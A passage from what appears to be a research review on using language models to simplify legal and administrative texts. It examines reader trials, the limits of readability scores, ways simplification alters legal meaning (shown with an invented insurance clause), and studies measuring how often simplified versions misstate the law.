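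The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the definition and the story together, so people who read the story had a second place to find the answer. Two people with legal training checked that the definition alone was enough, but the answer may still have been harder to find there. The statistical test also treated the 355 answers that non-native speakers gave to each type of question as if they came from 355 different people, when there were only 71. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the test overstates how certain the results are. The gain on exceptions might be large enough to remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but the gain on predictions might not.

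If the benefit for non-native speakers is real, the Google trial may have missed much of it. Guidroz and colleagues accepted only people who were native English speakers or used English as their main language, and about 93 percent of participants were native speakers. A new immigrant reading a letter about a residence permit might gain more from a simplified version than the average participant did.

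### Scores and opinions

Testing readers costs less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues spent about $2,400 on their trial, including a follow-up three days later. Many researchers instead settle for readability scores or a few people's opinions, both of which can be misleading.

Bećirović and colleagues collected the text of 181 cookie banners, used an AI model to identify the standard purposes each one mentioned, and replaced the text with ready-made plain-language descriptions of those purposes. Of the new banners, 158 scored higher than the originals on one German tool's comprehensibility scale. The researchers did not test whether visitors understood the new banners better or made different choices, and they say a study with users should come next.

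They also found a banner that already had a perfect score. It stated that the site used cookies, that visitors agreed to this by continuing to browse, and that there was a privacy policy. It gave no other information about what would happen to visitors' data, so they could understand every word and still have no basis for a decision.

The new banners are too long. One that covers cookies, personalised advertising and personalised content would need five of the ready-made descriptions, totalling more than 400 words. The descriptions are easy to read and far more informative, but few of the visitors who now close a banner of two or three sentences are likely to read them.

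*Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM* (Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores and opinions to study public notices at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil. The university's innovation office writes simplified versions of its notices to students by hand, which delays publication. The researchers gave ten notices from 2025 to eleven language models, told them to follow plain language rules, and scored the results on six readability formulas.

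Google's commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, improved every score, while most of the free models changed the scores little. Phi3, a small free model, got the highest score on one of the formulas even though seven of its ten notices were defective, with faults such as unintelligible text, a repeat of the instructions or long passages in English. Holanda and colleagues found these faults by reading all the outputs. Phi3 had scored well on the formula because it wrote short texts, including some that had nothing to do with the notice.

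Three lecturers and two students from the university then compared two of the original notices with versions by Phi4, a larger free model. All five thought the first notice was clearer after simplification, and four thought the same of the second. They disagreed about whether the new versions were fit to publish. The students approved both, but a lecturer who often helps to produce such notices rejected both and pointed out that one sentence in the second contained wrong information. Another lecturer worried that readers of the simplified version might feel they did not need the original.

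Five opinions are too few to measure anything, but the disagreement plausibly shows what happens when a student reads a simplified notice alone. The students, who were the intended audience, did not report the error. The lecturer noticed it, probably because of long experience with such documents. Unexpectedly, the lecturer also found a mistake in an original notice after reading the simplified version. An office that simplifies its texts before publication might catch some of its own errors.

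People can also misjudge good designs. Fishbane and colleagues showed pictures of the old and new summons forms to 301 members of the public without saying which was which. Only 47 percent thought that people with the new form would be more likely to appear in court, which is no better than chance, so a public vote might have led the city to keep the old form. Among 145 prosecutors, defence lawyers and other professionals, 69 percent chose the new form.

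### Readers with intellectual disabilities

The evidence is thinnest for the people who might need simplification most. Guidroz and colleagues mention studies of German texts that compared 18 people with intellectual disabilities with a control group of 18, and a similar study of Spanish texts with 23 dyslexic readers. Groups this small can reveal large effects, but they would not detect a 4-point gain like the one in the Google trial, because individuals differ too much.

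Other researchers have asked professional writers of easy-to-read texts to judge a program's output. These writers can spot a long sentence or an unexplained word, but they are not the intended readers.

The large trials would also have been hard for weak readers to take part in. Google's participants had to read questions with five possible answers each, and some sets of answers were nearly as long as the text itself. For someone with very limited reading skills, the quiz would itself be a reading test. Only 3 percent of participants either had not finished high school or declined to state their education, and two thirds were "extremely confident" in their English. In the OECD's survey, about a quarter of adults read at or below the lowest level. The trial's average gain may therefore understate or overstate the gain for weak readers, and the results are not enough to tell which.

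A test for people with intellectual disabilities would need a different form. Researchers could read the questions aloud, use pictures, or ask people to show what they would do with a letter. They would also have to decide what counts as success, because many of these readers deal with official letters with a relative or support worker. An easy-language letter could succeed if it helped the two of them discuss the decision, even if the reader could not answer five-option questions alone.

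### What short quizzes leave out

In a pilot study with longer texts, Google's researchers found that participants who could look back at the text searched it for the answers, so the test measured how well people found information more than how well they understood it. Shortening the texts made the experiment cleaner, but searching is a large part of reading a legal document. A policyholder with a flooded kitchen has to find the right clause among forty pages. In the trial, the researchers had already chosen the relevant hundred words or so, and readers knew from the question what to look for.

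A good simplified version of a long contract might help people find information in it, for example by putting the deadlines first, as the New York form did with the court date. A version that omits the clause numbers a landlord's letter refers to might make searching harder. Quizzes on single paragraphs would not detect either effect.

The quizzes also mainly tested whether people could recognise what a passage stated. Several of the legal questions in the Google trial asked what a doctrine is or what it prevents. A lay reader usually needs to work out what a text means for their own case, as the prediction questions in the storytelling trial required. A tenant might correctly pick "the tenant must give 30 days' notice" from a list and still send the letter on the wrong day.

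Paid survey participants also have less motivation than real readers, because they have nothing to lose if they misread a lease and may want to finish quickly. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that this lowered scores in every group. Their pilot also asked for written answers, which would reveal misunderstandings better than ticking a box, but many replies were too short to use. Someone facing eviction will read more carefully, perhaps several times, and might understand more of the original than a paid participant does. Simplification would then help them less than it helps people taking a quiz. But worry can also make it harder to concentrate, in which case a simple version might help more.

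None of the AI trials recorded what people did after reading. The New York study is a good model for trials that would, because it used a change the authorities were already making and measured an outcome that courts already record. A benefits office could introduce AI-simplified letters one district at a time and compare how many people reply by the deadline, send the right documents or appeal. It would also need to count the people who acted on a mistake in the letter, since a letter can increase claims by misleading people about who is entitled. The field experiments planned in Zurich could follow this model with social welfare documents.

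## In what ways can simplification change legal meaning?

Before anyone can count the people whom a simplified text misleads, they need to know which kinds of mistake to look for. A single sentence can contain most of them. Here is an invented clause from a home insurance policy:

> The insurer shall pay for loss from escape of water, save where the dwelling was Unoccupied for more than 30 consecutive days, unless the water was shut off at the mains throughout, provided that notice is given within 14 days of discovery.

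Elsewhere, the policy defines "Unoccupied" as nobody authorised having slept in the dwelling. "Escape of water" is the insurance trade's term for water that gets out of a home's plumbing, heating or appliances. Here is a simplified version, also invented, of the sort that a chatbot could easily produce:

> We pay for water damage if your home has not been empty for a month. Tell us within 14 days.

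The simplified version has 20 words instead of 42 and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3 instead of 19. It is easy to understand, but it would mislead many customers about their insurance because it changes almost every part of the clause.

| Binding clause | Simplified version |
|---|---|
| shall pay | pay |
| loss from escape of water | water damage |
| dwelling | your home |
| Unoccupied (a defined term) | empty |
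| more than 30 consecutive days | a month |
| unless the water was shut off at the mains throughout | (nothing) |
| provided that notice is given | Tell us |
| within 14 days of discovery | within 14 days |

An insurer would decide a claim under the clause like this:

pay = escape of water AND (Unoccupied for 30 days or fewer OR water off throughout) AND notice within 14 days of discovery

A customer who had only the simplified version would apply a different rule:

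pay = water damage AND home not empty for a month

The simplified version no longer mentions turning the water off. It also makes "Tell us within 14 days" a separate instruction, so giving notice no longer seems to affect whether the insurer pays.

### Exceptions

A family turns the water off at the mains and leaves home on 1 June. When they return on 11 July, after 40 nights, the hot water tank has split and the water left in it has ruined the floor. The home was Unoccupied for more than 30 days, but an exception applies because the water was off throughout, so the insurer has to pay if they report the damage in time. The simplified version leaves out this exception, so the family concludes that they have no claim and pays for a new floor.

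This mistake harms the customer and saves the insurer money. A family that reads only the simplified version before a long trip learns that it will lose its cover, but not that, under the full clause, turning off the water would keep it insured, so it may leave the water on.

The clause contains an exception within an exception, so the harm depends on which one the simplified version drops. Suppose it dropped both, leaving only a promise to pay for any leak the customer reported within 14 days. A family that went away for 40 days with the water on would then wrongly expect the insurer to pay. Le listed nine error types for explanations of Vietnamese statutes, including missing exceptions and missing core conditions. Neither type distinguishes between readers who end up expecting too much and those who expect too little, which matters most to someone deciding whether to claim.

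### What the clause covers

On 3 October, a storm drives rain through another family's roof while they are at home, and they report the damage the next day. Rain that comes through a roof is not an escape of water, so the clause does not cover it. The family still expects the insurer to pay, because it is water damage. Another part of the policy may cover storms under its own conditions, but the family may not look there because they think they already have the answer. They may even have ordered the repairs. If the insurer wrote the simplified version, it also has to deal with a claim and a complaint that its own wording caused.

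"Water damage" is also narrower than the original in one respect, because a "loss" can include money, such as the rent a landlord cannot collect while a flat dries out. Whether the insurer has to pay for lost rent would depend on the rest of the policy, but a landlord who reads about damage to "your home" has little reason to check.

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, describe similar mistakes in simplified scientific texts. In one example, a study found that aspirin made heart attacks less likely in patients over 50 but not in younger ones, and the simplified version reads, "It reduces the risk of heart attack." They call this overgeneralisation. The opposite mistake, overspecification, replaces a category with one example. If an insurance policy covered water leaks but the simplified version mentioned only "burst pipes", a family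 whose washing machine leaked would wrongly think it had no claim.

People also widen the scope of texts, sometimes because they are following the rules of easy language. *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé, 2025) compares a campaign text from the European Disability Forum with its easy-language version. In the original, the Forum called for EU "Member States" to recognise each other's decisions about who counts as disabled, through a common card. In the easy-language version, the card was to be "used by all countries in Europe", which would include Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Nobody loses a right because of this change in a campaign text, but the same wording in a leaflet for cardholders could lead a disabled traveller to expect a discount in Zurich that does not exist.

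### Defined terms

The policy's definition of "Unoccupied" depends on who slept in the home. The everyday word "empty" might mean that nobody is there, nobody lives there, or there is no furniture.

Suppose a family moves out on 1 September so that builders can replace the kitchen, and a pipe bursts on 12 October. The insurer can refuse to pay because nobody authorised has slept there for 41 nights and the builders needed the water on. Most people would not call the home empty, since the builders have been there every weekday. If the family had known the definition, it might have avoided the refusal by having one member sleep at home every few weeks.

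In another case, a family goes away on 1 June for 40 nights and leaves the water on. A neighbour sleeps in the home, with permission, on 20 June, and a pipe bursts on 5 July. The insurer has to pay, because the longest stretch without an authorised person sleeping there is 19 nights. But after five weeks away, the family could easily conclude from the simplified version that its home has been "empty for a month". Replacing the defined term can therefore mislead customers in either direction, and customers cannot tell this from the word "empty".

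Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, give an example from Quebec law. "Automobile" and "vehicle" mean much the same thing in everyday speech, but the province's road safety code distinguishes them. According to their summary of the code, an automobile is a vehicle that moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile. Changing "automobile" to "vehicle" in an insurance policy might make a cyclist wrongly think that the policy covered a bicycle. Changing "vehicle" to "car" in a traffic rule might lead a cyclist to ignore a rule that applies to bicycles.

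Even people who know that two words differ in law can overlook the difference when they classify mistakes. Beauchemin and colleagues asked law students to mark four types of error in simplified insurance sentences: invented facts, omissions, inconsistent terms and confusions. Under the instructions, changing "automobile" to "vehicle" was not an inconsistency if the simplified text used "vehicle" throughout. A student could still have marked the change as a confusion, but only after noticing that the two words have different legal meanings.

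Many other terms get their meaning from court decisions rather than a list of definitions. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows someone to treat a person differently because of age if they can show that it was "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Zimina-Poirot and colleagues quote a ChatGPT version in which whoever does so must prove that they had "a good reason" and that their actions were "fair and reasonable". An employer that stops training its older staff to save money may think it meets that test. A tribunal would also ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. The simplified version might persuade an employee to drop a strong complaint, or an employer to adopt an unlawful policy.

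In the human version, the charity Citizens Advice wrote that the law allows different treatment "if there's a good enough reason". It added the helpful example of a doctor's practice that gives free flu vaccinations only to people over 65, because flu is more dangerous for them. However, it left out who has to prove the reason, a point that ChatGPT kept.

### Time limits

A pipe behind a kitchen cupboard starts to drip on 1 March. The family finds the leak on 20 March and reports it on 30 March. The clause gives them 14 days from discovery, until 3 April, so they are in time. The simplified version gives no starting point for the 14 days. If they count from the day the leak began, they will think the deadline was 15 March, five days before they found the leak, and may not report it at all. Kimble made a milder change of this kind when rewriting the contract clause about legal claims, starting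 a ten-day period on a different day.

Replacing "more than 30 consecutive days" with "a month" in an insurance exclusion can lead some people to give up payments they are owed. The original clause excludes absences of 31 nights or more, but some calendar months are shorter. A family that is away from 1 February to 1 March 2027 has been gone for a month but only 28 nights, so it is covered under the original wording but appears not to be under the simplified version. An absence from 1 June to 1 July, which is 30 nights, is also covered. If "a month" means a calendar month, the new wording never leads anyone to expect a payment that the insurer does not owe, because every absence of 31 nights or more lasts at least a month.

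The simplified version also omits the word "consecutive", so owners of a weekend cottage might add up all the nights when nobody slept there and conclude that they have no insurance cover for most of the year.

### Duties and requests

Changing "shall pay" to "We pay" is probably harmless, because most customers would read "We pay" as a promise. "We may pay" would turn the insurer's duty into a choice, and a customer who relied on that wording might accept a refusal they could have fought. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, as the drafters of Rule 56 found when they replaced "shall" with "should".

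Simplification changes the notice requirement more seriously. A customer finds a leak on 5 May, waits for the plumber's invoice, and reports the damage on 25 May, 20 days later. On the most natural reading of the clause, notice within 14 days is a condition of payment, so the insurer can refuse the whole claim. "Tell us within 14 days" keeps the deadline but sounds like a request to be prompt, and it omits the consequence of being late. Laws in some countries limit an insurer's right to refuse a claim for late notice, but customers who know about the condition do not need to rely on those laws.

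Simplification can also do harm by turning a request into a requirement. Suppose a benefits office asks for a bank statement because it would speed up a decision, and the simplified letter reads, "You must send a bank statement." Someone who cannot get one may give up a benefit they were entitled to.

Studies of chatbots' general writing give little support to the idea that they weaken duties out of politeness. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and language models use words that express obligation. The models used "should" and "have to" less often than people did, but they used "cannot" at least as often. They also used "need to" at least as often when answering questions or giving instructions. The texts included stories, answers and student essays but no simplified legal documents, so the results do not show what happens to duties when a contract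 is simplified. "Need to" is also ambiguous, since "You need to tell us within 14 days" could be strong advice or a condition of payment.

### Added details and lost doubts

All these mistakes are avoidable. A more careful simplified version, again invented, might read:

> We will pay for loss caused by water escaping from pipes, tanks or appliances in the home. If nobody has slept in the home with permission for more than 30 nights in a row, we will pay only if the water was off at the mains for all of that time. You must tell us within 14 days of finding the leak. If you do not, we will not pay.

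This version gives the right result for every family in the examples above. However, it has 70 words, compared with 42 in the original, and it still changes the legal meaning in two ways.

The first change adds a list of pipes, tanks and appliances, none of which the original mentions. The list helps readers see that rain does not count, but it is incomplete and so makes the promise narrower. Someone who lets their bath overflow on 9 November may see that baths are not listed and conclude that they have no claim.

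Added examples can cause similar problems. Le asked four models to explain each statute to a lay reader and give a practical example. The law students who checked the results found that the models were better at rewording a rule than at applying it to a new situation. Even a correct example can mislead if it leaves out a condition. Under the invented clause, "If you go on holiday for three weeks and a pipe bursts, you are covered" is true only if the customer reports the leak in time. A customer back from a three-week holiday may recognise their own case and read no further.

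The careful version also removes an ambiguity. In the original, "provided that notice is given" comes at the end of a long sentence. It most naturally applies to the whole promise, especially with a comma before it, but a lawyer could argue that it applies only to the exception for homes where the water was off. Then the customer who reported a leak after 20 days would still get paid if they had been living at home. The argument might succeed, because courts in many countries decide real ambiguities in consumer policies against the insurer that wrote them. "If you do not, we will not pay" presents the insurer's reading as settled, so a customer who trusts it will not make the argument.

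*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how language models can settle a disputed word on a single reading. It gives a familiar example from legal theory, whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. A judge would normally compare possible definitions, consider the purpose of the rule, and justify the choice. Judges have begun to put such questions to chatbots. The American judge Kevin Newsom, for example, used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". A judge can weigh the chatbot's answer against other sources, but a lay reader of a simplified text may not learn that the original word's meaning was disputed.

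It is harder to say whom this harms. A customer with a weak argument might be better off with a clear answer than a legal debate they cannot afford. But an insurer that writes the simplified version has an interest in how the doubt is resolved, and the reader should at least know that the wording is open to dispute.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Some of these families are more likely than others to discover the mistake. Those with rain damage or builders in the kitchen will claim, and the insurer will refuse. They will probably complain, and someone may then compare the simplified version with the policy. The families who turned the water off, found the leak late or went away for February will not claim, so they may never find out that they were entitled to money.

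People who wrongly think they are not covered are unlikely to complain, so an insurer that corrected its leaflets only in response to complaints would fix wording that overstated the cover and leave wording that understated it. The remaining errors would save the insurer money, even if it had no bad intentions. The same could happen in a benefits office, where people who wrongly think they are not entitled do not apply.

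### Why language models make these changes

#### Pressure to shorten

Simplification can drop legal conditions because each one adds words, and both readability formulas and instructions such as "make this simpler" favor shorter text. Google's scoring rule explicitly let a gain in readability make up for missing claims.

Some deletion is legitimate, and Vendeville and colleagues try to define when it becomes an error. They treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the insurer pays for escape of water". Leaving out a fact is an error only if it is important for the purpose of the simplification:

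lost content = important facts in the original − facts in the simplified version

This works reasonably well for a scientific abstract, because a writer can judge which findings the audience needs. It works less well for a contract, because the importance of an exception often depends on what happens later. Turning the water off matters only to customers who go away for more than 30 nights, and it may be impossible to know in advance whether a customer will. Exceptions are also hard to treat as separate facts. The 30-day limit changes when the insurer pays, so a text can correctly say that the insurer pays and still be wrong about a particular claim.

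Telling a model to be accurate may not stop it from changing a text's meaning. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when told to be accurate, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, often by leaving out details that limited a result. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. The texts were scientific, and the models, which included ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. But leaving out a limit on a medical finding is much like leaving out a condition in a policy.

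Le argues that GPT-4o, one of the models tested, made its explanations readable by removing conditions. That may explain its mistakes, but the study's results suggest that the deletions were unnecessary. On average, 253 non-experts rated GPT-4o's explanations 4.55 out of 5 for readability. They rated Grok-1, another model of the same period, 4.93, and the law students found no oversimplification in its explanations. However, Grok-1 missed some exceptions and got some examples wrong, so its explanations were not safe to rely on either.

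#### Everyday meanings

Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, in which "vehicle" and "empty" rarely have a special legal meaning. Asking for simple language seems to make models even more likely to use the common meanings.

Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English nouns with several distinct meanings. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave both the animal and the piece of sports equipment when asked for an ordinary definition of "bat", but only the animal when asked for one in simple language. The researchers counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning, or at least pointed out that there were others or asked for context. The table shows the percentage of complete answers for three ways of asking.

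| Model | Ordinary definition | "In simple language" | "Like I am 5 years old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80 | 37 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 69 | 25 | 2 |

When a model left out some meanings, it was more likely to keep the common ones. This is a concern for legal terms, whose technical meaning is usually the less common one. However, the models had no context in this test, while a model simplifying a whole contract can use the surrounding text. Simplifying a contract also requires the one correct meaning of a term rather than a complete list, so the percentages are not error rates for legal texts.

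The models could mostly produce the missing meanings. When Ellinger and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning", GPT-4o mini's share of complete answers in simple language rose from 22 to 57 percent, but its ordinary definitions became less complete. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of better and worse answers. For words outside the training set, its share of complete simple answers rose from 50 to 76 percent, but the model then often replied in English to questions in other languages. Whether models drop meanings therefore seems to depend heavily on what developers and users ask for.

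#### Missing definitions

A model that simplifies a passage without the rest of the document cannot apply definitions that appear elsewhere. Beauchemin and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, passages of one to five sentences from insurance forms, without the rest of the contract. It simplified a definition of the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, without any obvious change of meaning, because the passage contained everything it needed. But in another passage, it changed "Under the following conditions" (in translation) to "Under certain conditions". Readers of the new version would no longer know that the conditions came next, and they would still need to look up "exclusion no. 15", which the model had kept.

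Newer models have the same weakness. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested three models on questions about terms whose meaning depended on a definition elsewhere. In one contract, "Term" meant the period from the signing date to a fixed end date. Asked how long one side had to keep its insurance in force, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly with that definition but wrongly without it.

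Common words with a new meaning caused more errors than unfamiliar words. In a set of questions with invented definitions, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, answered 36.5 percent of questions about such words incorrectly when it did not have the definition. The error rate was 12.7 percent for made-up words and 4.2 percent for words with their usual meaning. A simplifier is therefore more likely to misinterpret a redefined common word, such as "Unoccupied" or "Term", than an unfamiliar Latin phrase. In a separate test in which the prompt stated the new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed it 99.8 percent of the time.

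Uploading the whole contract is therefore better than pasting in one clause, but it may not solve the problem. Some systems search long documents and pass only a few passages to the model. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with commercial contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. Even when they gave GPT-5.6 Terra the definition, it corrected only about half of its errors on contract questions, and it got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions also refer to other parts of a contract, so one definition may not be enough.

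Asking a model again is not much protection against a misread term. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, the same questions ten more times. In 41 percent of the cases where its first answer was wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer every time. A reader who gets the same explanation twice may take this as confirmation. The experiments used model-written multiple-choice questions, some with faulty answer keys, and did not ask for simplified text. They are still good evidence of one way simplification can change meaning, because a model that misreads a term when answering a question will probably misread it when rewording the clause.

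#### Rules against negatives

Some style rules also change meaning. One common rule in easy language is to avoid negatives, which many people with reading difficulties find hard to follow. Applying this rule to exclusions, prohibitions and exceptions can change their meaning, because they all express a negative.

The campaign text that Zimina-Poirot and colleagues examined demanded that EU investments "must not finance inaccessible infrastructures". In the easy-language version, countries should use the money "to make things better for people with disabilities". This turns a prohibition into a general aim, although it is easier to read and the researchers regard it as an effective way to remove a difficult negative. A government could build a railway station without a lift, spend some of the money on ramps elsewhere, and plausibly claim to have made things better. Human writers made this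 change, but a model instructed to avoid negatives could easily do the same to an insurance exclusion.

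## How often do automated versions misstate the law?

Researchers have rarely counted the mistakes in simplified legal texts, because finding them takes legal training and a lot of time. In the most detailed attempt, Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify passages from Quebec insurance forms. Five law students then judged how well each version kept the legal meaning.

### Insurance forms in Quebec

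FrJUDGE is a collection of 297 French passages, each up to five sentences long, from home and car insurance forms. The researchers left out titles and anything a readability formula rated easier than college level, so the collection represents the hard parts of a policy.

Beauchemin and colleagues gave the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo a short instruction to rewrite each passage in simple sentences and keep the meaning the same. They capped each answer at 100 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 70 words of French, so the model's rewrites of long passages may have been cut off.

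The judges were native French speakers in at least their second year of law school at Université Laval. They practised on 15 other passages, then had up to five minutes to judge each passage. Like the model, they did not have the rest of the contract.

Each student scored the legal meaning from 1 to 10, beginning with a choice between three brackets:

| Bracket | Scores | What it means |
|---|---|---|
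| Accurate | 7–10 | The version seems to convey the legal details and exceptions properly |
| Seems imprecise | 2–6 | It conveys them badly and slightly misrepresents the law |
| Off-track | 1 | It is obviously wrong |

The student then started from the top score in the bracket and took off one point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or confusion (a statement that conflicts with the original). Most of the students were reluctant to call two texts legally equivalent, so even a 10 means only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved".

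The choice of bracket can affect the score more than the errors do. Suppose two students notice that a version omits a coverage limit. One considers the version accurate overall and gives it 9, and the other considers it imprecise and gives it 5. Their scores differ by four points, although the missing limit itself lowers a score by only one point, the same as an inconsistent word.

The five students gave the versions an average score of 6.3, but each student's own average was more than a point away from that. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest share of versions that each student could have scored below 7, the bottom of the accurate bracket. These limits are calculated from the student's average and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread.

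| Student | Average score | Standard deviation | Possible share below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 3.06 | 15–46% |
| B | 7.35 | 3.10 | 16–50% |
| C | 7.94 | 2.96 | 13–38% |
| D | 4.36 | 3.25 | 47–86% |
| E | 4.33 | 3.53 | 51–81% |

Student C judged at least 62 percent of the versions accurate, while Student E judged fewer than half accurate. A company that tested its tool with only one of these students could therefore report either result.

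The paper gives no totals for the four types of error, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo mostly left things out or mostly added them, which a policyholder would want to know.

### Why the students disagreed

The students gave the same score only 26 percent of the time. That is a harsh test on a ten-point scale, because a 9 and a 10 count as a disagreement. Some of the matches would also have happened by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

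alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw tentative conclusions, and the students' alpha was 0.10. If the calculation treated any two different scores as equally far apart, chance alone would have produced about 18 percent agreement (1 − 0.74 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.10), only a little less than the students reached.

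Most of the disagreement was between students A, B and C, who gave more 10s, and D and E, who gave more 1s. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that legal knowledge may have led D and E to think of context and court decisions that the model did not have. If so, their scores are probably closer to the truth, and the other three students missed real errors. But D and E may instead have applied a stricter standard for the accurate bracket, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

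Beauchemin and colleagues do not regard the disagreement as a problem, because they think it reflects how hard legal interpretation is. That explanation would be convincing for a few disputed clauses, but two students scored the 297 passages about three points lower on average than the others did. This looks more like a different standard than many separate legal disputes. A single error rate from this study would mostly reflect the choice of standard.

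The students did not have the full contract, which adds to the uncertainty. One car insurance passage says that the named insured is the "real owner" of the vehicle and the holder of its registration. The simplified version, which scored 8 on average, says that the named insured owns the vehicle and holds its registration. Dropping "real" is harmless if the contract never distinguishes between kinds of owner, but it could matter if another clause deals with someone who holds the car on behalf of somebody else. The students also judged, by majority vote, that this version was no easier to read than the original.

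The students had no human-written versions to compare with GPT-4 Turbo's. Students this strict might also have given about 6 to lawyers' versions of the same passages.

### High marks with many errors

Le asked law students to grade the four models' explanations of Vietnamese statutes for accuracy and to record each error. Each model explained 60 articles from the penal code, civil code and land law twice, for 480 explanations in all. Two students checked each explanation separately before the group settled any differences. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Students may find it easier to agree on whether an exception is missing than on whether a text "seems imprecise".

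| Model | Accuracy mark (out of 5) | Errors in 120 explanations | Missing exceptions | Wrong or irrelevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.71 | 196 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.65 | 141 | 23 | 42 |
| Grok-1 | 4.39 | 89 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.78 | 168 | 22 | 33 |

The students gave Claude 3 Opus the highest mark for accuracy, but they also found the most errors in its explanations, about 1.6 in each. The marking scheme helps explain this, because getting the core rule right was worth 40 percent of the mark, completeness 30, clarity 20 and a suitable example 10. An explanation could state the main rule correctly, misread one legal term and still score well. The students recorded 41 misread terms for Claude 3 Opus, more than for any other model. A reader whose case depends on a misread term would be worse off with that explanation than with one that got a lower mark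 for being unclear.

Every model left out exceptions at about the same rate, in 16 to 19 percent of explanations, assuming no explanation missed more than one. Grok-1 made fewer than half as many errors overall as Claude 3 Opus, but it left out exceptions about as often. Le describes Grok-1's failures as almost entirely bad examples and invented details in those examples, yet nearly a quarter of its errors were missing exceptions. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary statutes, because Le chose articles known to be complex, many with several exceptions and conditions.

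The students recorded no cases in which a simplified version left out something from another article that the original referred to. Perhaps few of the articles depended on others, or perhaps the students did not check the references. Le acknowledges that practising lawyers might have found subtler errors than the students.

### Expert opinions

The newest model in any of these studies is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. *Translating Legal Texts to B1 Dutch Language Level* (Hanhart, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested it along with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller models. The models rewrote summaries of Dutch court decisions for readers at B1, an intermediate level on the European scale for language skills. Legal experts, linguistic experts and an AI judge checked the results.

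Hanhart concludes that recent models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, can reliably produce much more accessible texts while "largely maintaining the essential legal meaning", with occasional shortcomings. This is more encouraging than the Quebec study, perhaps because the models were better. But the originals were already summaries, and their writers had probably removed many of the conditions and qualifications that a model could lose. "Largely" is also not an error rate, and a version that keeps nine conditions out of ten would fit that description but still mislead a person to whom the tenth applies.

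People rating meaning on a five-point scale can give high scores to very short versions. Three volunteers checked the Brazilian collection LegalSim-PT and gave its simplified documents 4.3 to 4.7 for meaning. For comparison, Scalercio and colleagues also had them rate versions of the same documents by another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one half of the sample, these versions averaged 64 words, while the originals in the set that half was drawn from averaged 577. The volunteers still gave them 4.2 for meaning, although the question was supposed to cover essential omissions. A 64-word version is unlikely to keep every condition in a typical legal document of that length, so the volunteers were probably judging whether it had the right gist.

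Scalercio and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B, judge 400 documents, and they gave the LegalSim-PT versions between 4.6 and 4.8 for meaning. On the half of the collection's test documents where the filters were least confident, the volunteers gave 4.3 and the AI judges 4.6 and 4.8, though the volunteers rated only 20 of those 200 documents. The two AI judges agreed closely on meaning, with a kappa of 0.86. This is some evidence that they applied the same standard, but both could have missed the same omissions.

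Rabbani and colleagues relied on automatic measures for the English-language SIMPLE-LAW collection, including one that detects invented content. Such a measure can catch a benefit that is not in the original, but it is unlikely to catch a missing exception, because everything in the simplified version still comes from the original.

Legal training does not guarantee a careful rating either. Athugodage, Mitrofanova and Gudkov (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Russian Legal Text Simplification*, trained small models on official documents paired with commentaries from the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Twenty people, five of them with legal training, gave each simplified text a single score from 0 to 10 for language, readability, content and factual accuracy. Raters with and without legal training both preferred one model's texts to the newspaper's commentaries.

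One of the four documents was a law on seed production. The lawyers' favourite model turned it into something like a garbled news report, with quotations from officials and a passage about the cost of tractors. The version from the model preferred by people without legal training began by stating twice that Russia was introducing a self-isolation regime, apparently because its training data included pandemic rules. The scores were averages over four documents, so these may have been the worst cases. Even so, raters who had compared the texts with the law would have been unlikely to rank either model above a human commentary.

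Reading comprehension questions can give more specific results than these vague scores. Agrawal and Carpuat (2024) used them to evaluate simplified texts in general in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* If people can answer a question from the original but not from the simplified version, that points to a specific loss of information. For a contract, though, the questions would have to cover every condition and exception.

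### From one sentence to a whole document

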